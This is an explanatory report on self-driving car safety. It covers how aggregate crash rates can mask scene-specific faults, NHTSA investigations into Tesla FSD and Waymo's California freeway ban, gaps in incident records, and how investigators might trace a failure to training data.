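A fleet can have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still fail every time in one kind of scene. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fleet has Waymo's overall injury rate of 0.67 per million miles. Once in 10 million miles, or 0.1 times per million, a car meets a particular arrangement of roadworks, and it always crashes and injures someone. Human drivers crash there once in 100 encounters. In all other driving, the fleet has 0.57 injury crashes per million miles, so its overall rate is

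$$0.57 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.67$$

Over 271 million miles, the fleet meets these roadworks 27 times and has 27 crashes. Human drivers would have had 0.27, so the fleet is 100 times as dangerous as they are in this scene. Yet it has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall, and fixing the fault completely would only raise that figure to 85%. The 27 crashes would also be hard to spot in a table that sorts crashes by type, because some would count as single-vehicle crashes and others as collisions at junctions.

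The fault matters much more if the fleet moves to a city where such roadworks are common. If a car there encounters them once every 200,000 miles, or five times per million, the fleet's injury crash rate rises to 5.57, while the human rate rises only from 3.77 to about 3.82. The fleet's rate would then be 46% higher than the human rate, with the same software.

Staged tests like Dongchedi's can find such a fault in a few runs if someone thinks to stage that scene. They do not measure how often the fault occurs on ordinary roads, so a poor pass rate cannot be used to estimate a crash rate.

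## Incidents and safety investigations

Incident records come from ordinary roads, so they can reveal faults that testers did not anticipate. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects complaints from owners and requires makers to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. If the reports suggest a defect, the agency opens a preliminary evaluation. It can then begin an engineering analysis, which typically precedes a potential recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

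A regulator can decide that a car is unsafe without finding out why its network behaves as it does. None of the official files described here lists biased training data or imitation as a cause of a failure. Poor camera images, a wrong map, a hand-written rule or an inattentive driver could often explain the same incident.

### Teslas at red lights and in the wrong lane

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise at all times. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. The table shows the main types of report. Some reports allege more than one type of violation, so they are counted in more than one row.

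| Alleged behaviour | Makers' crash reports | Complaints | Media reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running a red light, not stopping fully or misreading the signal | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane or turning the wrong way into a road | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Going straight on from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 4 | 6 | 1 |

In all six red-light crashes, the car entered the junction on red and collided with other vehicles, and four of the crashes injured someone. In at least some of the incidents, the car seems to have stopped completely first. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which led NHTSA to suspect that the problem "may be repeatable". The agency understands that Tesla has since dealt with that junction, but does not describe how.

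Repeated incidents at one junction suggest that something about the place contributed. The signals might be hard to tell apart, or the car's map might link the wrong signal to the lane. Some complaints allege that the car detected or displayed the wrong signal. A learned shortcut could have the same effect, for example if the network has learned to start the car when cars in the next lane set off.

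Imitation is another possible explanation. In most US states, drivers may turn right at a red light after stopping, so recordings of good driving contain many cars that stop and then set off on red. A network could copy this without learning that it applies only to right turns. No public evidence favours this explanation over the others. The copycat problem is an unlikely cause of these incidents, because it would keep a stopped car stationary.

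Driver inattention could explain why nobody intervened, but not why the car moved, unless the driver pressed the accelerator. Tesla says FSD requires a fully attentive driver, so NHTSA is examining whether the car's unexpected manoeuvres leave even an attentive driver enough time to react.

Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a Chinese article about the investigation, reports that investigators took the full stops as a sign that the system had seen the light and then made a wrong decision. NHTSA's opening file contains no such finding, and the inference is weak because a car can correctly stop for a red light and then, twenty seconds later, mistake another lane's green arrow for its own signal.

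By December 2025, the number of reports had risen to 80, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Of the 22 additional reports, 18 were complaints, and publicity about the investigation could have encouraged these. The alleged defect now explicitly included violations at rail crossings. Sina reports that a Tesla using FSD drove onto railway tracks in Pennsylvania in June 2025, and that a freight train hit it minutes after the people inside got out.

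Tesla's answers were due in January 2026. Tesla explained that its keyword searches had returned many unrelated items and that its staff still had 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). NHTSA extended the deadline to February and, in a second memo with the same title, gave Tesla until 13 April to describe its tests and software changes. Sina reported that, as of September, the case was still a preliminary evaluation and NHTSA had not ordered a recall.

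### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened another FSD investigation in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026, when it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million cars, and NHTSA is examining six more incidents that may be related. The file that closed the first stage and the file that opened the engineering analysis are both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

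Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone in mid-2021. It also added a program, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. The alleged defect is in this program. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before impact. In Tesla's responses, NHTSA also found crashes in which FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

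Tesla started work on an update to the program in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also said publicly that a newer technique, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

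The limits of the cameras are one obvious explanation. If sunlight has turned part of an image white, training cannot recover what was there. But if a person can still make out the vehicle ahead in the same raw image, the camera recorded enough information and the software failed to use it. A shortage of training examples with glare or fog would then be a more plausible cause, though not an established one.

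The warning threshold is another possible cause. In an invented example, visibility is poor during 1% of driving time. A detector recognises 90% of this time and gives false alarms during 2% of the rest, so the share of its alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.02} \approx 31\%$$

Engineers might raise the threshold to reduce false alarms. If the detector then recognised 60% of the bad conditions and gave false alarms during 0.2% of the rest, about 75% of its alarms would be correct. It would also miss 40% of the bad conditions, four times the share it missed before. The network and its training data would be the same in both cases.

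In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, NHTSA asks about such thresholds and about changes meant to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking. NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed a warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime, which might have made drivers less likely to notice it. The letter quotes public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk, including "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and NHTSA asks whether they imply that the system is more capable than it is. Drivers who believe such statements may supervise less closely, so inattention and system design are hard to separate as causes.

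Under the same letter, Tesla must also give the size of its training datasets, the number of examples with fog, glare or airborne dust, and ten randomly chosen examples for each condition that triggers the program that detects poor visibility. These requests cover two versions of that program, not the network that drives the car. The answers could show that the detector was trained on very few foggy scenes, but not whether the driving network was.

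### Speeding near schools and other human habits

If, as Mobileye argues, imitation favours common faults over rare good behaviour, cars that imitate human drivers should speed where people do. A petition that NHTSA received in September 2026 alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) covers about 1,000 vehicles and lists four reports, none of them of a crash. Three of the four are social media reports included in the petition.

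NHTSA is still evaluating allegations that Tesla's robotaxis sped in school zones and has not decided whether to grant the petition, although Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) calls this a probe. If the cars did speed, they might have missed the signs, their maps might lack the hours when the lower limit applies, or Tesla's engineers might have allowed them to exceed every limit by a fixed amount.

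A test could help distinguish these explanations. Suppose the limit on a road is 35 mph, or 20 mph when the school zone is active, and human drivers usually slow down only to 28. A car that drives at 35 whether or not the zone is active has probably missed the sign or lacks data on the zone's hours. If it slows to 25 there and also drives 5 mph over the limit on other roads, a fixed allowance above the limit is more likely. If it slows to 28 and also matches the usual human speed in other school zones, imitation is the better explanation.

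The cause of the assertive, human-like habits reported in Waymo's cars is similarly unclear. The cars might have copied human drivers, but Waymo also trains them on their own trips. A reward for making progress could teach a car to push into a gap without any human example, and engineers could deliberately make it less hesitant. To find the cause, Waymo would have to compare versions of the same network from before and after each stage of training. If the habit was already present after the imitation stage and later stages did not strengthen it, the car probably copied it from human drivers.

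### Tesla's release in China

After Tesla's 2025 release in China, drivers reported that its cars broke local lane rules, and the company described limits on the data it could use for training. This case fits distribution shift better than the others here, because lane rules and markings differ between countries. For example, training data drawn mostly from American roads may include few lanes reserved for buses at certain hours.

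But the cars might also have lacked map data about the lanes, or followed a hand-written rule designed for another country. More Chinese recordings would not necessarily fix the problem, because some Chinese drivers break the lane rules. Drivers' reports tend to come from people who noticed something wrong, and do not include a count of the lanes the cars used correctly.

Sina reported that by September 2026 Tesla had built a data centre in Shanghai to store Chinese road data within the country, and a local centre for AI training. The full version of FSD was still awaiting approval for ordinary owners, while several hundred employees tested version 14.2 in cars with newer hardware. If this version obeyed the lane rules better than the 2025 release, the local data would be only one possible reason, because much else had changed.

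A better experiment would be to train the same network twice on equal amounts of data, replacing some foreign recordings with Chinese ones the second time. Wayve's gains from American recordings make it plausible that Chinese recordings would help, but they do not show what caused the errors in Tesla's cars.

### Waymo in closed freeway lanes

In November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from driving on the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three driverless Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that a Waymo had also tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco.

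The department was particularly concerned because the problem had happened before. After Waymo cars drove into construction zones in May, the company and the regulator put restrictions and corrective measures in place, and in June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis to address the problem. The November ban will stay in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the fault.

Waymo stressed that the incidents near the Route 101 construction site caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides elsewhere to "evaluate our performance". It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that this was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted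 freeway rides in California.

Three Waymos made the same mistake at one site, which suggests a systematic fault, but the failure rate is unclear without knowing how many others passed the site correctly. It was 100% if only those three cars arrived and all entered the closure, but 1% if 300 arrived. The cars might also have followed each other or relied on the same outdated map, in which case the errors were not independent.

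Dataset bias is a plausible cause because freeway closures vary widely and are much rarer than open lanes. The simulated models that relied on traffic cones instead of the object blocking the lane show how narrow a learned rule about roadworks can be. But those were research models trained on a few artificial scenes, while Waymo's cars also have a separate layer that checks each path. If that layer mainly checked for possible collisions, it might approve a path through an empty closed lane. That layer would then be partly at fault, even if the driving network had proposed the path.

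It is unclear why the earlier measures did not prevent the repeat in November. They might have addressed the wrong cause, or they might have worked only for closures that looked like those in May. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes on ordinary streets doesn't help answer this question, because the comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways.

### What incident records leave out

The public account of a crash can fail to identify which system was driving. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that Tesla's own data confirm that driver assistance was on when a Model 3 killed an 82-year-old man in New Jersey. The headline gives the system as "Full Self-Driving/Autopilot". These are separate driving modes, so the crash is not evidence about FSD until someone establishes which one was in use. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in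 three more fatal crashes*, find the same ambiguity in redacted federal records.

A system can also be on shortly before a crash without controlling the car at impact. In the low-visibility investigation, NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was on at any time from 15 seconds before the crash until it ended. This prevents a maker from excluding crashes in which the system switched off at the last moment, but it also includes crashes in which the driver took over. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) describes a crash in which federal investigators found that the driver had taken over. Early reports that a system was on therefore do not establish what caused a crash. *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (The Straits Times, 2026) includes such reports about a fatal crash into a Texas home.

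Most incident lists also lack a measure of exposure. NHTSA's first file on red lights gives the number of Teslas with FSD but not how far they drove with it on, so its 58 reports can't be converted into a rate per mile. The agency has asked Tesla for the mileage, but judging how often the cars run red lights would also require knowing how many they encountered.

Sina quotes Tesla's figures of more than 10 billion miles driven with FSD worldwide by May 2026 and one major collision per 5.3 million miles. Critics in the same article object that many of these miles are on simple roads such as highways, while the figures for human drivers include city streets and bad weather.

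The count of incidents is uncertain too. In the low-visibility investigation, Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. A separate audit, opened with NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), concerns numerous crashes that Tesla reported several months or more after they happened. The count could also be too high, because several people may report the same incident and some complaints may be mistaken.

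Software changes make it even harder to link an incident record to a cause. NHTSA's FSD investigations cover all versions, including those that Tesla labelled "Beta", so some incidents may involve software with a different design from the end-to-end system that Elluswamy described in October 2025. Tesla also updates its cars during investigations. It released six updates to a remote-driving feature before NHTSA closed a separate investigation into it, and the sixth added object detections from another neural network. Electrek reports that NHTSA cited the low number and severity of incidents, but said that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed. Determining whether an update made incidents rarer would require the mileage driven on each version.

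The public sees less than the regulator does, because companies can ask NHTSA to treat information as confidential and must then provide a redacted version for publication. The regulator's access is also limited. In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked how FSD perceived each signal, whether this conflicted with the map, what the car planned to do and what the driver did, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. These records can show where the failure occurred, but not what in training led to it. NHTSA did not ask for the trained driving network or the recordings it learned from in either the December or the July letter.

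### Tracing a failure to the training data

Before attributing a failure to training data, a regulator would need to reproduce it with the software version, map and sensor recordings from the incident. For a car that stopped at a red light and then set off, the replay could begin just before the car moved. If the car stayed still in the replay, the later recorded images would no longer match its position, so the test would need a simulation of the junction from that point.

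Investigators would then change one fact at a time, as in the simulator experiments. The table gives some examples.

| Suspected cause | Change in the replay | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The network misread the signal | make the red light larger and clearer | the car stays |
| The map linked the wrong signal to the lane | correct the map | the car stays |
| The network followed its neighbours | keep the cars in the next lane still | the car stays |
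| The network copied right turns on red | remove the road on the right | the car stays |
| The driver pressed the accelerator | remove that input | the car stays |

Testing each change would require many runs, and control runs that altered something irrelevant. More than one change might keep the car still. For example, a network could follow neighbouring vehicles only when its reading of the signal was uncertain.

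If the car stayed stopped only when neighbouring vehicles did, investigators would know which cue the network used, but not why it had learned to use it. They would next search the training data for scenes in which neighbouring vehicles set off while the car's own light remained red. If such scenes were rare, biased data would be a reasonable suspicion. If they were common, the cause might be the loss function, the network's design or insufficient training.

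The maker could test that suspicion by retraining two versions of the network, one with 10,000 extra scenes where the neighbours move and the car must wait, and the other with 10,000 extra ordinary red-light scenes. Suppose the original network fails in 40 of 100 new test scenes, the first version in 5 and the second in 36. If that difference held across several training runs, it would be good evidence that the missing scenes were a cause of the failures. One run of each version would not be enough, because results can vary widely between runs, as they did across Codevilla and colleagues' twelve.

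Such an experiment requires the maker's data, computers and training program, so a regulator would probably have to order the company to run it and have independent engineers check the work. The regulator would not need the results before ordering a recall, since a car that repeatedly drives through red lights is dangerous whatever the cause. Knowing the cause matters more when the maker proposes a remedy. Correcting the map at one junction would be enough if the map was wrong only there, but if the network had learned to follow the cars around it, it could make the same mistake at other junctions.
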